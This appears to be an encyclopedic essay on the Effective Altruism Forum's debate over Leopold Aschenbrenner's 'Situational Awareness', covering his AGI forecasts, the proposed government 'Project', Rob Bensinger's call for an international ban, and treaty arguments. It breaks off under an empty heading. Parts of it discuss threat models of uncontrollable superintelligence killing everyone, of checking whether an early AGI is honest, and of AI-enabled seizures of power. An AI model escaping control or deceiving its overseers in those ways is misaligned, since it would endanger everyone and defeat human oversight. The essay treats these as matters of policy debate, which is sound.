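# The Effective Altruism Forum's debate over Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

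## The essays and how the Forum took them up

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays about where artificial intelligence is heading and what the United States should do about it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI able to replace expert office workers could exist by 2027, that far more capable systems would follow about a year later, and that the US government would end up running the effort to build them. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, began arguing about the series within days and were still checking its predictions in 2026. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them already believed that advanced AI might kill everyone. Aschenbrenner shared that fear, but most of the argument was about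 what he wanted done in response.

### The author

Aschenbrenner came from the same community as the Forum's readers. As a student he co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism chapter, and he later worked for the Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until it collapsed in 2022. His blog, For Our Posterity, includes a 2021 post called "Burkean Longtermism" (longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to the far future) and a March 2023 post called "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment".

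At OpenAI he belonged to the Superalignment team, which the company launched in 2023 to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI in four years. Its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained that it had struggled to get computing power. This account comes from Nonlinear's audio version of the June 2024 newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI. OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of class slides on the essays, attributes the dismissal to an alleged leak of sensitive documents. Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation, and the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also describes it as disputed.

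He dedicated the series to Sutskever, and the people he thanked include Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which was then the movement's largest funder. In a note at the front, he writes that everything in the essays is based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field "or SF-gossip". He had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which some Forum readers held against him.

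### What he argues

The essays form a chain, and each critic tends to attack a different link, so it helps to have the links in order.

By AGI, artificial general intelligence, Aschenbrenner means AI that can do the work of an expert who works entirely through a computer. He cares most about AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Other writers use a stricter definition, which requires a machine to match people at nearly every intellectual task. AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense could be bad at many things and still speed up AI research, which is all the next step of his argument requires.

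Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reaches this date by extending trends in computing power and algorithms, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a tenfold increase), and adding the gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as tools or step-by-step reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. By this comparison, a second jump of the same size would reach the level of an expert.

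In Aschenbrenner's account, the next step is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. He argues that once developers can run hundreds of millions of AGIs, they can use them for AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This feedback is usually called an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner grants that experiments need scarce chips, and that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be much harder to automate than the rest. He expects such obstacles to slow the explosion, perhaps by a year or two, but doubts that they would prevent it.

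Aschenbrenner argues that whoever builds superintelligence first would hold a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fielded a force of comparable size but lost quickly to a coalition whose technology was a few decades ahead. He thinks that with superintelligence doing the weapons research, a one-year lead might be enough, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

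Aschenbrenner projects that by about 2030 a single training cluster could cost more than a trillion dollars and draw around 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity.

All that spending produces a model whose weights are a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner thought the labs' security was far too weak to keep out a foreign intelligence service. His worst case was China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He worried nearly as much about the theft of research ideas, since an algorithmic secret could be worth as much to a rival as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. In June 2024 he warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

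Aschenbrenner also discusses alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In 2024, developers relied heavily on people rating a model's answers. He argues that this method fails once models produce work that people can't check, such as a million-line program. He considers alignment unsolved but solvable, and hopes to hand much of the work to the first AGIs. He admits that "muddling through" in this way is "in some sense a terrible plan".

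He also thinks China can still compete. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese firms, but China could already make chips that he estimated were about three times worse for the money. It also builds power plants faster than the United States does, and it could steal whatever else it needs. He fears that a Chinese government with superintelligence might make its rule permanent. He therefore wants the United States to keep what he calls a healthy lead, ideally a year or two, so that it can slow down for safety at the dangerous moments, which nobody could do in a close race.

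The last step in his argument is the prediction that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI programme, which he calls "the Project". AI companies might keep their names and work like defence contractors, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers, but the national security state would be in charge.

Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities. He offers one story of how the decade could go and calls it the modal, or single most likely, outcome. That outcome could still have a probability below 50%, so a reader who takes "AGI by 2027" as a flat forecast overstates his claim. His rhetoric makes this misreading easy because he puts very confident headline sentences before the caveats, as Kannegieter (2024) complained in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the security-law site Lawfare.

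The Project's second ambiguity is whether it is a forecast or a recommendation. Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes the idea. But he also thinks people should welcome this, because he doesn't trust the companies' security and doesn't trust their founders with so much power. One group of critics would later criticize him for combining the two.

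### The Forum

The Forum opened in 2014 and moved to a rebuilt site in 2018, according to the references in the EA Forum's own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Anyone can read it. Its writers include charity and foundation staff, academics, students, and many people who work on AI safety or AI policy. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from members with more karma count for more. A high score therefore shows that established members thought a post was worth reading, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed with it. Scores from different months are hard to compare because the number of voters changes.

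Aschenbrenner started from premises that many Forum readers held (AGI may be close, and misaligned AI could be a catastrophe), but his case ended in a national contest to build the technology they feared. The same case from an outsider might have drawn little reaction. He also dismissed much of the work they did for a living. A lot of AI governance work in 2024 concerned rules and standards for companies, which were the wrong target if governments were about to take the companies over. He called the people most worried about AI "doomers" and described them as prescient but ossified in their thinking.

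Some Forum members also worried that officials would mistake his view for the movement's. Members later argued over whether he counted as an effective altruist. Some thought his time at the Future Fund showed that he did. Others pointed out that he had moved to OpenAI and then to an investment firm, that he no longer seemed to use the label, and that many people in the movement disagreed with him.

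### The order of the discussion

Kannegieter dates the release of the essays to 4 June 2024. The PDF is marked "Updated June 6, 2024", and Aschenbrenner's blog archive lists its page for the series under 14 June, when the debate was already well under way.

The debate on the Forum began with a linkpost, a short entry that points readers to something published elsewhere. The member who posted it called the series excellent and well argued, and asked what others thought. In one stored copy, the post has 87 karma and seven comments, which are less favorable than the post itself. One commenter agreed with many of the observations but thought that Aschenbrenner's solutions, like the dangers he described, tended toward catastrophe. Another feared that if security officials first met the idea of superintelligence in this form, they would keep thinking of it as a contest with a winner and a loser.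 A third relayed AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's view that Aschenbrenner had overestimated how fast algorithms improve. Two of the three later lines of criticism already appear in these comments.

In one of the seven comments, a member said they were writing a detailed summary for people put off by the essays' length and promised it within a day or two. The summary did much to shape how the Forum understood the essays. In it, the member set out the objections Aschenbrenner considers and his replies, and pointed out that he gives no probabilistic forecasts. The member also stated bluntly that the essays implied AI governance work on company regulation was missing the point.

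Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, wrote the first full reply from someone who shared most of Aschenbrenner's premises. MIRI's mid-June newsletter summarised his argument, so he must have posted it within about ten days of the release. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, Bensinger (2024) agreed that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away rather than 50 or more, that a mistake could kill everyone, and that the developers were not serious about the risk. He praised Aschenbrenner for saying so plainly but rejected his conclusion. Bensinger argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the United States should lead an international alliance to prohibit it.

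Later in June a member who called himself an AI pessimist, by which he meant that he saw no evidence AGI was near, posted a long critique of the essays as storytelling. He objected to their picture of a few hundred enlightened people in San Francisco while the world sleeps, their patriotic language, and their comparison of AI models to growing children. Commenters disagreed sharply. One thought the critique superbly reasoned. Another replied that he had attacked the essays' tone without giving any reason to think AGI was far off, and that it would be foolish to ignore a plausible danger because the messenger sounds like a propagandist. That reply has some force against the main text of the critique, which is mostly about narrative, but less against the technical footnotes, where he tried to argue that AGI is far off.

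Gideon Futerman, who posts on the Forum as Deogin, published *Against Aschenbrenner* on 15 July (Deogin, 2024). The post reached 238 karma, compared with 87 for the linkpost in the copies that show a score. Futerman drew on academic research into how governments come to treat something as a threat to survival. He argued that presenting superintelligence as a matter of American national security would make the dangerous world described in the essays more likely.

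Forum users were still discussing the essays in 2026. The post *How did Leopold do* calls them influential and uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to check their main claims against the evidence available that March. Commenters disagreed over how harshly to grade a forecast of AI revenue that had missed by less than a factor of two.

### Three ways to disagree

Critics of the first kind doubt the forecasts, which are the first step in Aschenbrenner's argument. They think the trends he extends give no good reason to expect AGI by 2027. If they are right, there is time for research and diplomacy, and an emergency programme would spend public money and restrict science for a danger that is not close. Their doubts also set them apart from Bensinger, whose call for urgent action depends on timelines nearly as short as Aschenbrenner's.

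Bensinger speaks for readers who broadly accept Aschenbrenner's forecasts and want a halt. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is hard but solvable in the time available, while these readers think the odds are so poor that winning the race would be no better than losing it. They also disagree with him about treaties. He considers a treaty fanciful between two governments that both understand the stakes, but they think it would be far easier than solving alignment on a deadline.

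Futerman's objection would hold even if Aschenbrenner were right about the dates and alignment turned out to be manageable. He and the readers who agree with him think the essays can help start the race they describe, because persuading officials that national survival depends on AI supremacy can lead a state to race whether or not the other side is racing. Like Bensinger, they want governments to show mutual restraint, but their case rests much more on how states behave once an issue is framed as "security" than on how hard AI is to control.

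Some readers draw on more than one of these positions. Kannegieter's August 2024 article, published outside the Forum, is mostly about the technical obstacles to AGI by 2027, but it opens with the Cold War's red scares and the domino theory as examples of what governments will excuse when they believe a struggle is existential.

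## Readers who doubted the forecasts

Aschenbrenner begins his case for AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness*' first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, by adding the gains from better algorithms to the growth in computation. For about fifteen years, the computation used to train leading AI models had grown by roughly half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, mainly because companies kept spending more. Better algorithms had added about as much again. Researchers measure algorithmic gains by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. For image recognition, the saving was about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty.

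The two gains multiply, so their OOMs add. Over the four years after GPT-4 they give:

10^(0.5 × 4) × 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 × 100 = 10,000

Aschenbrenner calls this total "effective compute". A 10,000-fold gain means that a 2027 model should be about as good as one trained with GPT-4's methods on 10,000 times GPT-4's computation. His best guess is higher, about five OOMs, or 100,000-fold. That figure is above what the trend rates alone produce because it assumes companies will spend enough for three OOMs of extra computation, which he called plausible, rather than the two he thought very likely.

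| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast, GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | Raw text predictor to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams. About five orders of magnitude of effective compute produced that jump, and Aschenbrenner expects another five to produce a second jump, to expert level. On the trend rates alone, the second jump would be a little smaller than the first.

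Unhobbling adds further gains. Aschenbrenner estimated that getting a model to write out its reasoning helped on maths problems as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that further training, tools and supporting software raised the success rate of the same underlying GPT-4 on its agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expected models to learn about a company as a new hire does, use a computer as a person does, and work on a problem for the equivalent of months, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4.

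Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged that companies were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". He guessed that companies would get round the shortage by having models generate their own data and practise on problems.

Aschenbrenner also responds to readers who find it suspicious that AGI would arrive in this decade in particular. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over years. Effective compute can grow by far more orders of magnitude in the 2020s than in later decades, because spending can't keep multiplying once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars. If the present build-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he thinks it could be a long way off.

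### From AGI to an explosion

In the *Situational Awareness* essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. He bases this partly on a guess that people think at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. The Forum member who called himself an AI pessimist complained that this figure has no source. He was right, but the argument could hold even if the figure were far off, because Aschenbrenner needs only a tenfold speed-up from a roughly millionfold increase in research effort.

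The harder problem is chips, because new ideas in AI need testing and 100 million researchers who share the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. He credits the most compelling version of the objection to his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning add so little to progress at the leading labs.

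Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers could get ten times as much out of the same chips. They could test ideas on small models first, as people do now. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days to train. They could also check their code thoroughly enough that experiments worked the first time. Colleagues at AI labs told him this would cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Each gain in efficiency would then let them run more experiments.

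The value of extra researchers depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, they soon add almost nothing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this substitution is easier in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest, and that there is a good chance the shortage of chips won't slow an explosion until its late stages. This is still a judgement, since nobody has yet run a lab on automated researchers.

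Dan Hendrycks thought that algorithms were improving too slowly for an explosion. The commenter who relayed this to the Forum wished Hendrycks had given his own rate, because "explosion" is vague. Later evidence counts against his view of the rate. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But we can't infer from a fast rate under human researchers what will happen once AI takes over the work, so Hendrycks could still be right about the explosion.

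### What the graph measures

The pessimist's main technical complaint was that the graph's vertical axis was unclear. He found that "OOMs" in the essays sometimes means computation, sometimes better algorithms or unhobbling, and sometimes ability. He also thought some of the examples weakened Aschenbrenner's argument. Image and video generators produce sharper pictures when developers give them more computation, but in his view this brings them no closer to general intelligence.

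One commenter defended the unit but admitted to not having read the post. Another, who had read it, gave a better reply, pointing out that Aschenbrenner defines all three gains in the same unit, the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Anyone can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. The commenter granted that unhobbling is much vaguer, but thought it was real. The pessimist then agreed that tools and step-by-step reasoning make models better. He still doubted that such gains would keep compounding, and said the combined total couldn't be measured even if one part of it could.

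The commenter was right about computation and mostly right about algorithms. The pessimist's complaint is stronger at the next step, from effective compute to ability. Lewis (2026) has since made that complaint more carefully in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has units like that. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Epoch AI's capabilities index rises in a shallow straight line while METR's measure of task length curves steeply upward, and Lewis regards the two as showing essentially the same thing on different scales. This doesn't affect the OOM sum, but it does affect the claim that five more OOMs will bring another jump of the same size, because nobody knows how to compare the sizes of two jumps in ability.

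The pessimist also thought that unhobbling protected the forecast from being proved wrong. If a critic finds something GPT-4 can't do, Aschenbrenner can say that the intelligence is there but hobbled. "Smart high-schooler" then describes a hypothetical GPT-4, and the real model's failures don't count against the description. The pessimist also asked why, if current models have the minds of smart high-schoolers and AI research is fairly straightforward, as Aschenbrenner says, ten thousand of them can't do it already.

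Aschenbrenner would presumably have to answer "hobbling" again. This seems a fair criticism of how he describes GPT-4, but it works less well against his forecast, which has a date. If companies can't give a model an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, it won't help him to say that the model is still hobbled, since he predicted that the hobbling would be gone by then.

Both complaints rested on a different idea of intelligence. The pessimist cared most about a preschooler's ability to learn and to plan that learning, because that is how a preschooler can eventually become a scientist. GPT-2 couldn't identify what it didn't know, find material to study and train itself on it, and he thought GPT-4 couldn't do so properly either. Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-2 to a preschooler leaves this ability out, but he expects his automated researchers to have it, and his calculation doesn't explain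 where it comes from.

Another Forum post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, also argues that AI needs vastly more experience than a person to learn the same skill. It says that making up the difference with more data and computation is physically impossible, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's calculations of how much computation further reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) would take. This would be a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's forecast if it relied on computation alone, but he also expected researchers to make learning more efficient. He compared existing training to skimming a maths textbook without doing the exercises.

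### The messenger

Some readers distrusted the author as much as the numbers. The pessimist thought that by writing of an enlightened few, Aschenbrenner could dismiss critics without answering them, as conspiracy theorists do. He also disliked the comparison with the Manhattan Project, since thousands of people in universities and companies around the world work on AI and nobody directs them all. He noted that the essays hardly discuss Europe, and feared that their nationalism would put off researchers outside the United States. He also said they portray China as unable to do its own research, which was less fair, because Aschenbrenner didn't expect China to rely on theft alone.

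Some forum members raised concerns about Aschenbrenner's financial interests. One commenter mentioned his new investment firm alongside his call for enormous American computing clusters. In a separate post, a member worried that Aschenbrenner and his investors would profit from faster progress even if it made AI less safe. Someone replied that it was suspicious to announce that AGI was coming soon while starting a business that benefits when people believe it, and that a hedge fund was a strange project for anyone who feared superintelligence.

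Other members were less troubled, arguing that even a large fund barely changes what Google does by buying its shares, and that an investor who loses money on bad forecasts has a reason to make good ones. The member who raised the worry also gave Aschenbrenner credit for losing his OpenAI equity rather than signing a non-disclosure agreement.

The commenter who accused the pessimist of attacking only the essays' tone wanted critics to address the forecasts directly. The pessimist answered that he wasn't trying to debunk Aschenbrenner. He said that if AGI really is close, warning about it in the style of a propagandist makes the warning easier to ignore.

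I

 think both points stand, but they answer different questions.

A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's numbers. Readers could check most of the OOM sum because it relies on Epoch AI's public estimates, but they couldn't check the parts that rest on rumour, such as the $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were said to be planning.

### The forecasts in December 2026

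Computation has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected, at least at one leading company. *Summary of Situational Awareness* lists his forecast that the largest training clusters would be 100 times the size of GPT-4's by about 2026, with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips drawing a gigawatt. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-4 took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 by the estimates Aschenbrenner used, so these models used at most 2.5 to 12.5 times as much, far less than 100 times. Companies may still have built clusters of the size he predicted, since a training run needn't use a whole cluster.

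Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If Ho and colleagues' rate held for the 3.7 years since GPT-4's release, algorithms added about 2.9 OOMs. Computation added at most 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs for those Claude models, for a total of 3.3 to 4. Aschenbrenner's trend rates give 3.7 for the same period, and his best guess gives about 4.6. This calculation is rough, and one company's models may not be typical, but it suggests that he was roughly right about the total and wrong about the split between algorithms and computation.

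Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 has held for work with checkable answers. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 160 hours, a working month, around August 2027, which fits Aschenbrenner's forecast of agents that work alone for weeks. But a model that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a worker, and Lewis's warning about scales applies to time horizons too.

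AI has advanced even further in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer (Andreas Maier, November 2026, "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2"). Decades of human work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37. The same month, three computer scientists published a long-sought algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (Scott Aaronson, November 2026, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen").

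These results are hard to reconcile with the pessimist's view that unhobbling improves a model only slightly. He could reply that writing proofs is still a narrow skill and that he was asking about the ability to learn. But his position would then have the same problem he found in Aschenbrenner's, because he could call almost any achievement narrow after the fact.

The doubters can find more evidence in ordinary professional work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which are serious faults in an AI researcher.

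"Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This was a large improvement in 13 months, but Fable 5.2's work still fell short of a professional's on most projects.

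The closest test of Aschenbrenner's central claim comes from OpenAI, his former employer. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

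If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast, which is far from an explosion. A tenfold speed-up would require people to do no more than a tenth of the work, so the speed-up depends heavily on how much work is left to people. OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks its staff chose to hand over, so the true share of research that AI can do may be quite different. Kaplan's view that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research also suggests that chips are still in short supply.

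Aschenbrenner allowed for some of this by describing a slower path, on which models from 2026 or 2027 are early versions of an automated researcher, the tenfold speed-up comes by 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after his date for AGI. None of these forecasts is due yet, and the forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 has about a year left. If it fails narrowly, Bensinger won't be much reassured, because his case for a halt doesn't depend on the exact year.

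## Readers who accepted the forecasts but wanted a halt

Aschenbrenner and Bensinger both expected superintelligence soon, and neither trusted private companies to build it. Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to take charge of the work, while Bensinger wanted governments to forbid it.

### The case for the Project

Aschenbrenner says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in technology, and that he changed his mind about AGI only after joining an AI lab. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he argues that security alone would justify government involvement in AGI. He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights if that became its top priority. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of the researchers and physical protection for the data centres, and only a government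 can provide some of this.

Aschenbrenner also asks who should control superintelligence. He expects it to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence, and thinks a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Employees couldn't prevent this by refusing to help, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. The US military already has the means to seize power, but he credits courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders with preventing it for centuries. He writes that the AI labs' own governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.

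Aschenbrenner's argument about safety depends on the speed of an intelligence explosion. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. Alignment measurements might look ambiguous, and a three-month delay to the next training run would give more confidence, but intelligence agencies might then report that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He wants a serious chain of command to decide whether to delay, though he admits he isn't confident a government would decide well.

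Only a country that is ahead can pause without falling behind. In his *Situational Awareness* essay on China, Aschenbrenner says that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without stopping. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. Competing American companies would struggle to use a lead this way unless they merged, since any company that paused alone would fall behind the others.

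Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to work with the government as defence contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be taken over by soldiers. He thought the companies would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide much of the money, and the Senate might confirm the people in charge. In a footnote, he points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one. By that standard, the Project would leave an unusual amount in private hands.

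### Bensinger's ban

Bensinger thought Aschenbrenner was wrong to treat superintelligence as a weapon that gives its owner an advantage. He compared it to a doomsday device, which kills its owner along with everyone else. He could imagine controlling it if the world had 50 or 150 years to prepare and understood the technical problem, but not on the timeline that he and Aschenbrenner both expected. On that view, a healthy lead would help little, because two extra years aren't nearly enough.

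Bensinger also doubted that developers could build the early AGI that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for alignment work. It would have to be limited enough to be safe and honest, yet clever enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve. Someone would also have to check that it was honest and that its solutions worked, perhaps within weeks. Bensinger granted that checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, but thought checking was especially hard in alignment.

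The international ban he proposed would last until the world was in a radically different position. As a first step, he suggested that governments that weren't yet convinced could restrict advanced AI development to a few computing clusters and monitor all of them under the same rules, with no exemption for any government. Companies could still rent the chips. This step was meant to make a later shutdown possible, because nobody can stop development without knowing where it is happening.

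He didn't want alignment research to stop, although he thought it had mostly brought AGI closer so far. He didn't think a ban would last forever, but he imagined that with well-designed laws and some luck, it might give people a few decades to work on alignment and enhance human intelligence.

One reader objected that closing the large clusters would push researchers to look for algorithms that need only modest hardware, and Bensinger agreed. The objection has become more serious since 2024 because better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress. As training required less computing power, inspectors who watched only the largest clusters would miss more of it, so they would have to keep lowering the size threshold or restrict research as well.

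### Which plan asks more of governments

Bensinger's post had 111 karma and 15 comments in the stored copy. The most useful exchange began when a commenter gave what they took to be Aschenbrenner's implicit reply, that getting every important government to believe in a high risk of doom and act together was "wildly improbable", and that plans that begin by getting everyone to agree are usually terrible. On this view, making institutions a little more sensitive to risk was also improbable, but less so. The commenter added that a ban would be fragile because chips and algorithms would keep improving while it held, so even a small lapse in enforcement could quickly become a catastrophe.

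Bensinger replied that the Project would require much more than a ban. It would need scientific breakthroughs on a very short schedule, in a field that had moved more slowly than forecasters expected. It would also need a giant bureaucracy to act almost perfectly, even though many of its staff would have wrong beliefs about AI. He compared this to solving a thirty-digit combination lock in a few years. Even if the government did everything right, superintelligence might take less computation than Aschenbrenner thought, in which case the United States couldn't keep it to itself. A ban, he argued, requires governments to prohibit a frightening and unpopular technology, and governments ban things all the time.

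Bensinger was partly comparing the hardest part of the Project with the easiest part of a ban. Passing a law is a yes-or-no decision, but enforcing an international ban for decades would also demand a lot of a bureaucracy, since it takes inspectors, intelligence work and states willing to punish cheating. His argument is stronger on the consequences of mistakes. Banning too much would lose some of the benefits of AI, but misjudging one training run could kill everyone if he is right about the danger.

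The commenter thought the choice turned on how likely catastrophe was to begin with. They put Aschenbrenner's world at 5% and MIRI's at 90%, though Aschenbrenner himself gives no figure. A rough calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose the Project ends in catastrophe with probability p. An attempt at a ban either succeeds and prevents the catastrophe, or fails and raises the danger by d, because people spent their effort on the ban instead of on preparing. The attempt is the safer choice if its chance of success is greater than:

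d / (p + d)

If a failed ban adds five percentage points to the risk of death, a ban is worth trying at a starting risk of 5% only if its chance of success is better than even (5/10). At a starting risk of 90%, a chance just over one in nineteen (5/95) is enough, so someone who already expects to die should accept very long odds.

This leaves out Aschenbrenner's other fears, such as a permanent dictatorship run from Beijing, and treats a successful ban as perfectly safe. But it supports the commenter's view that Bensinger and Aschenbrenner could agree completely about how governments behave and still choose different plans. The commenter had little hope that the two estimates would converge, because both sides seemed to rely heavily on their prior beliefs.

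### Whether a treaty could hold

Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty because he expects one side to break out of it. He thinks the American and Chinese governments will take the dangers seriously only once they understand how powerful AGI is, and by then they will also understand that a country a few months behind could stay behind permanently. Each will therefore be tempted to cheat and will know that the other is too. If the race is close, a secret crash programme could win it before anyone responded.

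In a footnote he compares this with nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that cheated by building more would still face destruction and gain little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few would have an enormous advantage. He thinks AI resembles the world with none, and adds that the naval treaties after the First World War failed to bring stability while technology was changing fast.

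Stephen Clare, another Forum member, thought this was one of the weakest parts of the essays. In a quick take, a short Forum post, he counted about 140 words on international cooperation in the 160-page document. His count is about right for the main text but leaves out the footnote, which is longer and contains the better argument.

Clare argued that breaking out might not be easy, since researchers were working on controls built into chips, oversight of cloud computing, and inspections. The incentive to break out might also be weaker than Aschenbrenner assumed if leaders decided that an all-out race was too dangerous, or if an agreement credibly gave them a share of the benefits and a say in decisions. Clare also argued that cooperation could be partial, as it was when the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on arms control, non-proliferation and anti-missile systems during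 the Cold War.

His point about partial agreements is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help Bensinger much, because a narrow deal on misuse would leave both countries free to build superintelligence. The point about verification depends on cheats needing large, visible data centres. The incentives to cheat depend on the dispute about alignment. In Aschenbrenner's account, a country that cheats gains a decisive military advantage, but if nobody can control superintelligence, it gains nothing and its people die along with everyone else. One commenter on Bensinger's post therefore thought the prospects for a treaty would be very bright if both governments believed that superintelligence was uncontrollable.

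Bensinger's treaty depends on what leaders believe about the danger of superintelligence. A government that wrongly thought it could control the technology would have a strong incentive to break the treaty. Leaders in Beijing and Washington would therefore need to see persuasive evidence of the danger before it arrives.

Aschenbrenner's own plan also ends in an agreement. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. He thinks China would sign because it would have no alternative. He acknowledges that a Chinese government that saw this coming might sabotage the American clusters first.

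Another commenter complained that people who favoured coordination rarely said who would run the institutions, who would pay for them, or what would happen when the United States and China disagreed. More detailed proposals followed. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* presented a conditional treaty, under which countries would pause when their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closer to Bensinger's request, with the full text of an example agreement and a plan for introducing it in stages. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows that states might want to begin with smaller steps, much like Bensinger's monitored clusters, that don't yet shut down research. These drafts answer the complaint about vagueness,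 but they can't show that China or the United States would sign.

### Whether one project would be safer

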